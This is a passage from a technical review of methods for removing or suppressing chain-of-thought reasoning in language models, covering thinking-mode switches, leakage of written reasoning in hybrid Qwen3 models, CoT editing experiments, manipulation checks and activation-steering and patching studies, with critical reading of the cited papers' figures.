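In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of three models in a survival game where some tasks need two or more players to act together or in quick succession. They could disable reasoning for Gemma-4-31B, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they could only reduce it to the lowest setting that Google's interface offers. Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% of the maximum to 9.7%, and Gemma's fell from 8.8% to 5.5%. Because Gemini's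 reasoning was only reduced, the two drops don't show which model depends on reasoning more.

Gemma's ablation may have been partial as well. Each player had a scratchpad for private notes, and with reasoning disabled, Gemma's notes grew from 153 to 228 characters on average. The share of notes containing words such as "will", "next" or "then" rose from 36.6% to 73.9%. Tessera and colleagues suggest that Gemma used the notes to compensate. (Gemini's notes shrank from 207 characters to 69.) A plan written in a scratchpad is explicit reasoning. To measure how much such plans helped Gemma, one would have to remove both the scratchpad and the reasoning. Removing the scratchpad alone barely changed Gemma's coordination score, but Gemma could still plan in its reasoning.

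### Closing the thinking block

A thinking budget limits how many tokens a model may write before its answer. Setting it to zero doesn't change the prompt or weights, and it suits studies that compare several budgets on one scale. This works only if the provider enforces the budget, and some don't.

The non-thinking switch is the usual choice for a hybrid model. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), developers typically build the switch by adding a control token to the prompt, such as "/think" or "/no_think", and training the model on examples of both kinds of response. The weights are the same in both modes, and the model has at least been trained to answer without written reasoning. However, the model follows the switch only because of that training, and nothing in the software prevents it from reasoning anyway. The examples of direct answers may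 also have taught the model a different tone or format, in which case the switch changes those as well as the reasoning.

A researcher with more control over the input can write the markers that open and close the thinking block, leave nothing between them, and let the model continue from there, which guarantees an empty block. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 already start their non-thinking responses this way. A model trained to always reason may have had no empty blocks in its training data, and it may behave oddly for that reason alone. Either kind of model can still write out its reasoning after the closing marker, as Zhang and colleagues found when they inserted a line saying that the thinking was over.

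### Leaving no room for steps

Capping the whole output at, say, five tokens makes a written calculation impossible. But the input doesn't mention the cap, so the model may begin "To estimate a fair price" and never reach a number. These failures are not random, because they fall on the questions the model tries to work through. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions immediately, gets 54 of them right, and starts working through the other 40 until the cap cuts it off. Its accuracy is 54% if the researcher counts the missing answers as errors and 90% if the researcher drops them. Neither figure is its accuracy without reasoning, because it never answered 40 of the questions. Writing the start of the answer for the model ("Price in euros:") prevents most of these failures. A cap is a good choice when answers are short and the researcher can supply that opening.

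A stricter method is to stop before the model writes anything, so that no text can contain reasoning. The researcher adds the opening of the answer, runs the network once over the input, and records the probability of each possible next token. These probabilities also show changes that don't alter the model's top answer, such as a wrong option rising from 0.2 to 0.4 without overtaking the right one. This method is best for multiple-choice questions and for studies that go on to examine activations, since there is only one forward pass to explain.

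This method requires a provider that discloses probabilities, and answers that differ in their first token. The bicycle prices from earlier would not meet the second requirement with a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits, because 370 and 300 both start with 3 and the anchoring would not show up in the data. The researcher should also report how much probability falls on admissible answers. If most of it is on "The" or "Let", the model was about to write something else. In the condition with reasoning, the researcher should add the same answer opening after the chain of thought and read the probabilities in the same way, so that both conditions measure answers alike.

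### Replacing the model

When a model's reasoning can't be switched off, researchers can use a non-reasoning sibling instead, as Kraishan did. The prompt stays the same, but the weights differ. The sibling may also write out reasoning before it answers. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a "non-thinking" release, on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. It wrote 9,932 tokens per answer and got 63.3% right, while the hybrid Qwen3-4B in thinking mode wrote 11,596 tokens and got 61.7% right. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same sibling averaged only 445 tokens. A sibling that answers briefly on one task may reason at length on another, so researchers have to check the sibling they use on the tasks they study.

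### Leakage in released hybrid models

Wang and colleagues measured how well the non-thinking switch works in Qwen3-8B. They counted the tokens and the reflection words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", in the model's responses to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Benchmark | Mode | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reflection words in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Thinking | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
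| MATH500 | Non-thinking | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| AIME24 | Thinking | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| AIME24 | Non-thinking | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| GPQA | Thinking | 59.1% | 7,451 | 66,152 |
| GPQA | Non-thinking | 47.9% | 1,365 | 616 |

The switch lowers accuracy on AIME24 from 63% to 24%. But the output still contains much more than an answer, since 4,062 tokens is several pages of text and an AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits. In one example, the model leaves its thinking block empty, works through numbered steps in the answer, writes "Wait — this is not correct", and ends with a wrong result.

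Counting reflection words detects only a small part of this. The totals cover repeated runs, and the group's 2026 paper gives per-answer rates for Qwen3-4B that imply about 5,000 answers on MATH500 and 300 on AIME24. If Qwen3-8B gave the same number of answers, it used about one reflection word per eight answers on MATH500 and three per five answers on AIME24. Most of the long answers therefore contain few such words or none.

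Wang and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, classify responses as "no reasoning", "implicit reasoning" or "explicit reasoning". They call reasoning "implicit" when it is written in the visible answer and the thinking block is empty, but this report counts such reasoning as explicit. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks, GPT-OSS-20B labelled 92–100% of non-thinking outputs "implicit reasoning".

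That range is uncertain. The 2025 paper presents it as a share of all non-thinking outputs, but Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the same figures as a share of the outputs that the reflection-word count had already flagged. If the later description is right, the figures are weak evidence of how common leakage is. The judge also seems to have used a narrow definition of reasoning. It labelled an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "no reasoning" on all three benchmarks, although that model's AIME24 answers averaged 1,729 tokens, a length that is hard to reach on a competition problem without writing any intermediate steps. The judge and the word count may both detect a self-questioning style and miss ordinary worked solutions.

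The example problem in the paper opens with "Please reason step by step". If the other problems did too, the model received contradictory instructions, and some of what the paper counts as leakage was the model following the prompt. An ablation study should remove such a line from both conditions before attributing leakage to the switch.

### Three models from one base

The paper compares Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the two differ in size, generation and training. Wang and colleagues also make a better comparison, between three models they trained from the same starting point on 80,000 examples each. (The starting point is Qwen2.5-7B-Base in the text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a table caption.) They trained one model only on long reasoning, another only on answers without it, and the hybrid on a mixture of the two in a ratio of about five to four.

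In thinking mode, the hybrid scored 86.1% on MATH500, about the same as the 86.7% scored by the model trained only on reasoning. In non-thinking mode, the hybrid scored 77.4%, but it still wrote 2,971 tokens per answer and used 64,622 reflection words in total. The purely non-thinking model scored 53.1% with 430 tokens per answer and no reflection words. Because the hybrid still reasoned in writing in non-thinking mode, its 77.4% does not show how many of these problems the network can solve without written reasoning.

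The leaked text may not explain the whole 24-point gap, because the hybrid also learned from reasoning examples, which might have improved its direct answers. The 53.1% score also doesn't measure unwritten computation, since 430 tokens is enough for many lines of algebra.

The MATH500 comparison is safer to rely on than the AIME24 one, where the leakage seems to vanish. On AIME24, the hybrid's non-thinking answers average 854 tokens and contain one reflection word in total. But the hybrid's accuracy and length match, to the second decimal, those the appendix gives for a different model trained on 140,000 examples in two stages, so the figures may be in the wrong table.

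### Can better training or a different architecture fix the switch?

Wang and colleagues found four changes to training that shorten non-thinking answers. The token counts here are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500:

- Increasing the training set from 20,000 to 140,000 examples cut answers from 2,214 tokens to 776.
- Using different questions for the two kinds of example, with 40,000 examples, cut them from 1,438 to 943.
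- Using twice as many non-thinking examples as thinking ones, instead of roughly equal numbers, cut them from 1,086 to 761.
- Teaching reasoning first and adding the mixture afterwards, with 20,000 examples, cut them from 2,214 to 870.

They suggest that reasoning examples dominate training when the two kinds arrive together, but they did not test this explanation.

The paper's main text does not mention that two-stage training can reduce non-thinking accuracy. According to the appendix, non-thinking accuracy on MATH500 was 13 points lower than with ordinary mixed training at 20,000 examples, 19 points lower at 40,000 and 11 points lower at 80,000. The gap closed only at 140,000. One would expect lower accuracy if the leaked reasoning had been helping.

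The recommended recipe combines two-stage training with 140,000 examples. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, it shortened non-thinking answers on MATH500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and cut reflection words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, it halved answer length, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, contradicting the claim that the recipe preserves accuracy.

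*Path-Lock Expert* changes the architecture instead. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Wang and colleagues give every layer two copies of the feed-forward part, one for each mode. The last control token in the prompt selects which copy all layers use until the response ends. Of the two copies, a training example updates only the one for its own mode. The modes share all other parts, including attention. The model needs about 1.67 times the storage but no extra computation per token.

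With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the starting model, this design scored 44.7% on AIME24 in non-thinking mode, with 4,101 tokens and 0.35 reflection words per answer. An ordinary model with the earlier two-stage training scored 35.3%, with 8,665 tokens and 6.01 reflection words. The advantage looks larger for Qwen2.5-7B, at 26.0% against 3.3%. However, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model's scores on two other benchmarks are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which used different training data, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

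The separate pathways reduce leakage, but 4,101 tokens is too long to count as a direct answer. The fall in reflection words is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had removed every non-thinking training example that contained one. On GPQA-Diamond, the Qwen2.5 version averaged 3,857 tokens per answer with a reflection-word rate of 0.00.

Both remedies produce a new model, so they can't clean up results from a released one. Further training can also introduce its own leakage. An ablation on a hybrid model is informative largely because both modes use the same weights, but Path-Lock Expert also gives each mode its own feed-forward copy. A heuristic in the non-thinking copy might be absent from the thinking copy, in which case we would learn nothing about how the model behaves when it reasons from the heuristic's survival in non-thinking mode.

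### Removing or editing part of the text

Researchers can also let the model reason, alter what it wrote, and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried four ways of doing this on a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests. They collected 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

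Early answering means cutting each chain of thought off after every sentence in turn, starting with no sentences, and asking the model for its answer at that point. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. If the model has already settled on its answer before the first sentence, that answer can't depend on the reasoning that follows, so early answering directly tests whether a behaviour needs the text. Accuracy alone can miss this dependence. On a logic test called LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, but answers depended on it more than on any other test except AQuA. On easy tests, reasoning has little to change, since the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without it.

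In another test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. In a problem about how many households own four televisions, they changed 24% to 20%. The model carried the error through to 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Mistakes again changed the most answers on AQuA and LogiQA.

The remaining edits tested whether the chain helps for reasons other than its meaning. In one, a second model reworded the chain without seeing the question, in case the original phrasing carried hidden information. Accuracy stayed about the same. Another edit replaced the chain with rows of dots to test whether extra tokens help by themselves, and this gave no improvement on these tasks. On seven of the eight tests, a smaller model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often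 than the largest model did, probably because the largest could already answer more of the questions without reasoning.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated this kind of experiment on nine models trained for long reasoning. They chose 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that every model had solved. They interrupted each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. These included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far. The same model then continued its own chain eight times, and it passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

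Most models passed almost every time. After the Wikipedia paragraph, one model wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War", and went back to its two-digit number. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with room to reason after each. However, recovering from the Wikipedia text made the reasoning chains more than half again as long in every model.

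Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, although it kept the meaning and had been harmless in 2023. In unaltered chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, compared with 7% in paraphrased text. The models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 8% of sentences. Most models' chains also became much shorter. The models of 2023 wrote so little that they probably didn't have much self-checking to lose. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all the models had already solved, so chance alone would cause some failures on a second attempt, but this can't explain why paraphrasing did more damage than the other changes.

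These results affect how to interpret an insertion test. In a four-sentence chain, an answer that survives a planted mistake suggests that the model did not use the text. In a long chain, the model may have corrected the mistake in writing, in which case it relied heavily on the text. Editing works as an ablation only if the researcher closes the thinking block immediately after the edit and asks for the answer, because a model that can keep writing can replace what the researcher removed.

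### A manipulation-check protocol

A manipulation check tests whether the written reasoning is gone. It should use the same questions, prompt and settings as the main experiment, because all of them affect how much reasoning the model still writes. Before looking at the results, the researcher should decide what counts as reasoning and how much is tolerable.

The researcher should first check the logged number of reasoning tokens, since collecting it takes no extra work. The number should be zero for every call, because a low average can still include a few long chains of reasoning. If the provider doesn't report these tokens, the researcher can't rule out hidden reasoning and should say so. The researcher also needs to check the visible answer for written reasoning.

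Answer length is the simplest of these checks, and its distribution matters more than its mean. If 95 answers are 5 tokens long and 5 answers run to 2,000, the mean is about 105 and the median is 5, and neither shows that one answer in twenty is long enough to contain written reasoning. It is more useful to compare the length with the shortest complete answer to the question than with the length in thinking mode. Qwen3-8B's 4,062 tokens are just over a third of its 11,395 in thinking mode, but far more than it needs to state a three-digit number.

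Reflection words are quick to count, but the counts are easy to misread. The share of answers containing at least one is more informative than the total, which a few rambling answers can inflate. Counts also vary between runs, and Wang and colleagues found 522 reflection words on MATH500 in one evaluation of their recipe and 1,535 in another. The list of items to count should include signs of ordinary working, such as "therefore", "step 1" and equals signs. A high count is good evidence that written reasoning remains, but a count of zero is only weak evidence that it is gone, because a paraphrased chain of reasoning can keep every step while losing many of its expressions of doubt.

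The last check is to have a judge model label each answer. The judge should not know which condition an answer came from, and the question should be about content: does the text contain an intermediate step towards the answer? Lei and colleagues gave their judge roughly this question. People then need to check the judge. von Recum and colleagues did so for the model that labelled their sentences as doubtful or not, using 400 sentences and four human annotators. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

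$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa between the model and the majority of annotators was 0.87. With half the sentences doubtful and half not, $p_e$ is about 0.5, so they agreed on about 94% of sentences. For an ablation study, the test set should include plain worked solutions without any "wait" or "hmm", since a judge seems most likely to miss these.

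If none of $n$ independently sampled answers contains written reasoning, the true rate of such answers could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). That is 6% for 50 answers and 1% for 300.

If some answers do leak, throwing them out is tempting but risky, because models may leak more on hard questions and the remaining sample would then be too easy. It is better to report results both with and without them, and to work out how much the leakage could matter. Let $\lambda$ be the share of answers that leak. The observed effect is then a weighted average:

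$$D_{\text{observed}} = (1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{leaked}}$$

In the bicycle example, the irrelevant stock number moved the non-thinking estimate by 70 euros. Suppose 40% of those answers contained written steps, and the number moved them by 60 euros, as it did in thinking mode. The answers without written steps would then have moved by (70 − 24)/0.6, or about 77 euros, and the leakage would have hidden more than a third of the difference between the two modes. If the leaked answers moved by only 20 euros, the others would have moved by about 103 euros. When plausible values for the leaked answers give such different results, the study needs a stricter ablation.

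## Suppressing reasoning inside the network

Prompts, settings and output caps act on a model's input or output. Anyone with access to the weights can also change the model's activations while it runs. Some of these interventions push the network towards or away from the state it is in when in thinking mode. Others leave the words of the chain of thought in the context but overwrite the activations at those positions, so that later computation can no longer use the original activations.

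### A direction for thinking mode

The thinking direction that Liu and Honavar use, mentioned earlier, is the difference between a hybrid model's average layer-20 activations in the two modes, taken over all the tokens it generates:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{thinking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{non-thinking}}$$

The length of $v$ is the gap between the modes. A model's "engagement" is the position of its average non-thinking activation along $v$, on a scale where 0 is the original model's non-thinking average and 1 is the original model's thinking average.

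Activations in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the non-thinking average is (1, 0) and the thinking average is (5, 3). Then $v$ is (4, 3), which has length 5. Further training moves the non-thinking average to (1.5, 3.5), a drift of (0.5, 3.5). The part of this drift along $v$ has length (0.5 × 4 + 3.5 × 3)/5 = 2.5, half the gap, so engagement rises from 0 to 0.5. The rest of the drift is at right angles to $v$ and doesn't affect engagement.

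Adding $v$ at every generated token (steering) moves the model by one full gap towards thinking, and subtracting it (counter-steering) moves the model back.

Liu and Honavar used this to check whether training hybrid models further in non-thinking mode makes them better at answering without thinking, as developers often report, or only teaches them to do in non-thinking mode what they could already do in thinking mode. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B in non-thinking mode with three methods: GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct final answers; supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning; and a self-distillation method in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. They tested checkpoints (saved versions) of each model on 120 competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

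After 500 steps of GRPO, Qwen3-8B's non-thinking average had moved almost straight towards its thinking average, by about two-thirds of the original gap between them. The thinking average had moved by only a tenth of that gap.

### Four outcomes and the leakage ratio

Training can raise accuracy by raising engagement or in some other way. To separate the two, Liu and Honavar cross the base or trained weights with base or trained engagement. Two of the four outcomes need no intervention. For the others, the researchers steer the base model by the amount the checkpoint drifted, or subtract that drift from the checkpoint. The accuracies for Qwen3-8B after 500 steps of GRPO are:

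| | Base engagement | Trained engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Trained weights | 34.9% | 47.2% |

Writing $Y_{w,e}$ for accuracy with weights $w$ and engagement $e$ (0 for base, 1 for trained), the total gain splits exactly:

$$Y_{1,1} - Y_{0,0} = (Y_{1,1} - Y_{1,0}) + (Y_{1,0} - Y_{0,0})$$

Here, 29.4 = 12.3 + 17.1 percentage points. The leakage ratio is the share of the gain that disappears when engagement returns to its base level:

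$$\lambda = \frac{Y_{1,1} - Y_{1,0}}{Y_{1,1} - Y_{0,0}} = \frac{12.3}{29.4} = 0.42$$

Nine of the 15 checkpoints had gained at least 12 points and drifted towards thinking. Their ratios ranged from 42% to 79% and averaged 54.5%. Within each model, counter-steering reduced accuracy roughly in proportion to the drift, regardless of training method.

The table also allows the same calculation with the base model's weights. Raising engagement in the base model adds 9.5 points, which is only 32% of the same gain. Engagement seems to raise accuracy slightly more with the trained weights, and there is no rule for choosing which weights to use in the comparison. With the base weights, the nine ratios would range from 28% to 73% and average 45%. The two calculations differ by an average of only 2.6 accuracy points across all 15 checkpoints, but that is enough for "most of the gain" to be true under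 only one of them.

Steering alone, with no training, recovered 92–110% of the best checkpoint's gain, but it needed a much stronger push than training had supplied. Both Qwen models did best at twice the full gap, the largest dose tested, where Qwen3-8B wrote 14,587 tokens per answer compared with 9,293 for the trained checkpoint. At one full gap, steering Qwen3-8B recovered about half of the gain. The result shows that the original model could already reach that accuracy when pushed into thinking, but it doesn't show that training raised accuracy in the same way. Adding $v$ to the trained Qwen3-8B checkpoint raised its accuracy to 55.3%, just short of the 55.7% that the original model reaches in thinking mode, and a stronger push lowered it again.

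The 17.1 points that remain after counter-steering might be a new ability to answer without thinking, or leakage that a single direction misses. When Liu and Honavar removed the whole average drift at layer 20, including the part at right angles to $v$, accuracy fell to 32.5%, but half of the gain remained. They note that $\lambda$ measures dependence on the single direction $v$, not on all possible leakage.

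### Controls, loops and a baseline that already reasons

Adding any vector to the activations might change accuracy, so the researchers built a second one for comparison. They averaged the activations over the clean solution that a model writes after closing its thinking block, then subtracted the non-thinking average. This "reference axis" represents the written solution without the deliberation before it. Adding one unit of it to Qwen3-8B halved the length of the model's answers and lowered accuracy from 17.8% to 15.9%, while adding one unit of $v$ raised accuracy to 33.5%. The reference vector was longer than $v$, so its failure to raise accuracy can't be explained by a smaller change to the activations.

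The controls for counter-steering are less convincing. The researchers subtracted whatever drift lay along the reference axis or along a random direction. In Qwen3-8B, the drift had a length of 10.5, of which 0.07 lay along the reference axis and 0.16 along a random direction. Subtracting these components hardly changed accuracy, but it hardly changed the activations either. A random change as large as the actual counter-steering would have been a better test. The only such comparison that provides substantial evidence is in MiniCPM4.1-8B, where the drift along the reference axis was about half as large as the drift along $v$. Removing it changed accuracy from 43.6% to 45.1%, whereas removing the drift along $v$ lowered accuracy by 13 points.

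Two MiniCPM checkpoints provide a different control, because training had made them worse and moved them away from thinking. Adding $v$ undoes this drift, and it raised their accuracy from 16.2% to 17.9% and from 6.8% to 8.5%. Adding twice as much raised it to 20.1% and 9.8%. The gains are small, but an intervention that only damaged the model would have lowered accuracy.

Counter-steering does cause damage, mostly by making the text repeat itself. In the checkpoint with the highest leakage ratio, a self-distilled Qwen3-8B, it increased the share of looping answers from 4.8% to 28.2%. To check whether loops explain the lost accuracy, Liu and Honavar counted only answers that ended normally, and 91% of the loss remained. But the accuracies they give for this check match the average of the models' best checkpoints, where at most 7% of answers looped, so the check is weak evidence about the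 79% at the top of the range. However, 84% of the questions that caused loops under counter-steering also caused them in the original model, so some of the looping is a return to old behaviour.

The estimate also depends on the suppression method. Counter-steering subtracts a fixed amount, which restores the average engagement, but individual tokens can still be above or below it. Liu and Honavar also tried a clamp that held every token at the base level, which is closer to what the equations describe. Averaged over all 15 checkpoints, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 24.0% with the clamp and to 22.6% with counter-steering. Both methods increased looping.

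The baseline is a bigger obstacle to studying unwritten reasoning than any of this. "Base engagement" is the level of the released model in non-thinking mode, where Qwen3-8B already writes 4,268 tokens per answer on these problems. After counter-steering, the GRPO checkpoint still writes 6,991. When the researchers counter-steered the original Qwen3-8B by a full gap, accuracy fell from 17.8% to 11.1%, but the answers still averaged 3,233 tokens. Counter-steering can show that a result depends on engagement in thinking, but on these problems it didn't stop the model from reasoning in writing.

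### Holding the text fixed

Another weakness of the vector $v$ is that its two averages come from different texts. Thinking mode produces longer text with many more signs of hesitation, so the difference between the averages reflects both the network's state and the words it is processing. The paper contains evidence of this. When the researchers ran steered text through the model again without steering, the activations still shifted along the thinking direction, even in layers below the one where they had added the vector.

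Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, avoid the problem by running the model on the same response twice, once after a thinking prompt and once after a non-thinking prompt. Any difference in the activations must come from the prompt. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO in non-thinking mode and tested them on 90 AIME problems. Qwen3-8B improved from 17% to 43%, and its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. After training, its activations on identical text had moved 56% of the way along the line from non-thinking to thinking. They had also moved a similar distance at right angles to that line.

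To test whether the gain depended on this shift, they ran the trained and original models side by side on the same tokens and exchanged part of their activations. The part they exchanged was a "think subspace" of eight directions at each layer: the average difference between the modes, plus the seven directions that captured most of the remaining variation. If the columns of $Q$ are these eight directions, then

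$$h_{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_{\text{target}} + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

Multiplying by $QQ^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the eight directions. With the trained model as target and the original as source, the exchange undoes what training changed in those directions and leaves all others unchanged. Unlike a fixed subtraction, it gives each token the value the original model would have had at that token.

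With two attempts per problem, the original model got 34 of 180 answers right and the trained model got 74. Exchanging the think subspace reduced the trained model's total to 44, removing 30 of the 40 additional correct answers, or 75%. Exchanging an equally large subspace containing the directions in which activations vary most removed only nine, and exchanging a random subspace removed none. The reverse exchange, which gave the original model the trained model's values, added 20 correct answers. Zhu and colleagues chose the number of directions, the layers and the main comparison before seeing any AIME results, which makes the finding more credible. However, the counts are small, and another run could easily change the 75% substantially.

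Exchanging only the average difference between the modes removed 22% of the gain, no more than the control subspace did. Liu and Honavar used one direction to remove 42–49% of the gain in their GRPO checkpoints of the same model. The figures aren't directly comparable because the training runs and interventions differed, but theirs is probably higher partly because their vector also contains differences between the texts. A mode can occupy more than one direction, so a null result from steering along a single vector is weak evidence that a behaviour doesn't depend on thinking.

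Zhu and colleagues also looked for what keeps the original model in non-thinking mode. Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking prompts differ only by an empty thinking block of four tokens. Information from those tokens can reach the answer only through attention heads, the components that copy information between positions. The researchers blocked attention to the four tokens in the 5% of heads that attended to them most. In Qwen3-8B, this moved activations 78% of the way towards thinking mode, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads. One head in layer 18 alone accounted for 44% of the shift that training had caused. These measurements used existing text, so they show a change in internal state, not in accuracy.

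When the researchers tripled the change that GRPO had made to the weights, 51% of answers contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although no block was open. Across the scaled models, the marker typically appeared 91% of the way through the answer, close to the 92% in real thinking mode. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 non-thinking responses. The marker's position is hard to explain unless training had revived the existing thinking mode. Accuracy rose to 72% at most, just below the original model's 74% with thinking on.

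### A single feature that starts written reasoning

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) intervened on individual features, which are smaller than a mode. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. With 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they looked for the features that differed most at the first generated token between a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt. They tried these features one at a time and kept those that raised accuracy. For the main test, they amplified a feature at the first generated token and did not intervene on later tokens.

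With a no-thinking token in its prompt, Qwen3-4B got 34.5% of the GSM8K test right with answers of 32 tokens. Amplifying one feature raised this to 60.0%, close to the 61.1% from a step-by-step prompt, and lengthened answers to 141 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B went from 46.7% to 88.8% with answers averaging only 53 tokens. Because the gains come with written steps, they aren't evidence of better unwritten reasoning, but they do show that amplifying one feature can undo an instruction not to think. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary phrases such as "Solve carefully" activated the same feature that the researchers steered, sometimes more strongly than a request for step-by-step reasoning. Leaving such a phrase in a non-thinking prompt may therefore weaken the ablation.

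He et al.'s mean-difference vector did not help Qwen3-4B (34.6%), although Liu and Honavar's raised the same model from 16.0% to 42.2% on much harder problems. He et al. suggest that averaging mixes reasoning with features of the dataset or prompt. But they take their vector from the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, whereas Liu and Honavar average over thousands of tokens of the model's thinking. Papers that report "mean-difference steering" may therefore be using different kinds of vectors.

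He and colleagues then did the reverse, giving Qwen3-4B a step-by-step prompt and suppressing 25 reasoning-related features at layer 29 throughout. GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average answer grew from 421 to 479 tokens. On a logic task, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%. At first sight, this is an ideal ablation because it removes the reasoning but keeps the text.

However, the same model gets 34.5% and 83.2% on these two tasks when it answers directly. If suppression had removed only the benefit of written reasoning, accuracy should have stopped falling at about those levels. Either the 25 features also support direct answers, or the model now writes bad steps and follows them. The output limit may also have lowered accuracy. On GPQA, this model's answers averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, which suggests a limit of about 512. If the same limit applied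 to GSM8K, many of the suppressed answers may have been cut off before reaching a result. Suppressing 25 unrelated features of similar strength, and counting the cut-off answers, would help separate these explanations.

### Patching the chain's own activations

Steering changes how much a model reasons, but it can't show whether an answer depends on a particular chain of thought that has already been written. To test this, researchers can leave the chain in place and patch its activations.

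Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turn this into a score called the CoT Mediation Index (CMI). They run a model on a question with a chain of thought, record the log-probability of a given answer, and then run the model on the question without the chain. At one layer, they replace the first run's activations at the chain's positions with activations from the second run, then run the remaining layers. The resulting fall in the answer's log-probability is the chain drop, $\Delta_{\text{chain}}$.

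Copying activations between runs disturbs a network wherever it happens, so part of this drop may have nothing to do with the chain. To estimate that part, the researchers patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the chain and average over several draws. This gives the control drop, $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. If a patch makes the answer more likely, they count the drop as zero. Subtracting the control drop leaves the effect specific to the chain, and dividing by the sum of the drops puts the score between 0 and 1:

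$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{chain}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{chain}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

Suppose patching the chain lowers the answer's log-probability from −1.0 to −2.5, and patching other positions as a control lowers it to −1.5. The drops are 1.5 and 0.5, so the CMI is 1.0/2.0 = 0.5. Patching the chain therefore lowers the answer's probability from 37% to 8%, while the control lowers it to 22%.

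The score measures how specific an effect is, but not how large. Drops of 0.0015 and 0.0005 also give a CMI of 0.5, although the answer's probability has barely changed. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues set the score to zero when the drops add up to less than 0.0001 and keep the denominator at or above 0.001, but these thresholds are too low to exclude such cases. Anyone who uses the score should report the raw drops with it.

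On 20 yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, the average CMI across layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for phi-4, a model nearly four times as large. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning makes a model depend more on its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 0.0014, and Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer. On 20 maths problems, DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot model, scored between 0 and 0.87. On ten questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, nearly all scores were zero. The paper calls low scores "bypass", meaning that the model may have reached its answer without using the written reasoning.

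That reading needs considerable caution, mainly for a reason Sathyanarayanan and colleagues give themselves. Attention copies information from the chain to later positions across the layers. If the necessary information has reached the position that produces the answer by layer 10, patching the chain at layer 20 changes nothing, even when the answer depends entirely on the chain. A low score at a late layer is therefore normal, and averaging over all layers obscures the early ones, where dependence should show. The index is better used to find the layer at which it falls, which is roughly where the information has left the chain. A test for bypass would patch the chain's positions from the first layer onwards.

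Another problem is that the models didn't write the chains in the prompts. In StrategyQA, the "chain" consists of facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset. The TruthfulQA prompts contain no chain, only the words "Let's think step by step" followed by the answer, so a score of zero there can't mean that a model ignored its reasoning. Both kinds of prompt also supply the answer, and the method measures the probability the model assigns to it without asking the model to produce one. The method copies activations between matching token positions, but a prompt without a chain is shorter, so many positions in a long chain have no match. The paper doesn't make clear what fills them.

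The results table also lists the same values for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B in every column, including the number of layers. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match on all of these, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Neither row is reliable enough to use without rerunning the released code.

### Scoring single steps

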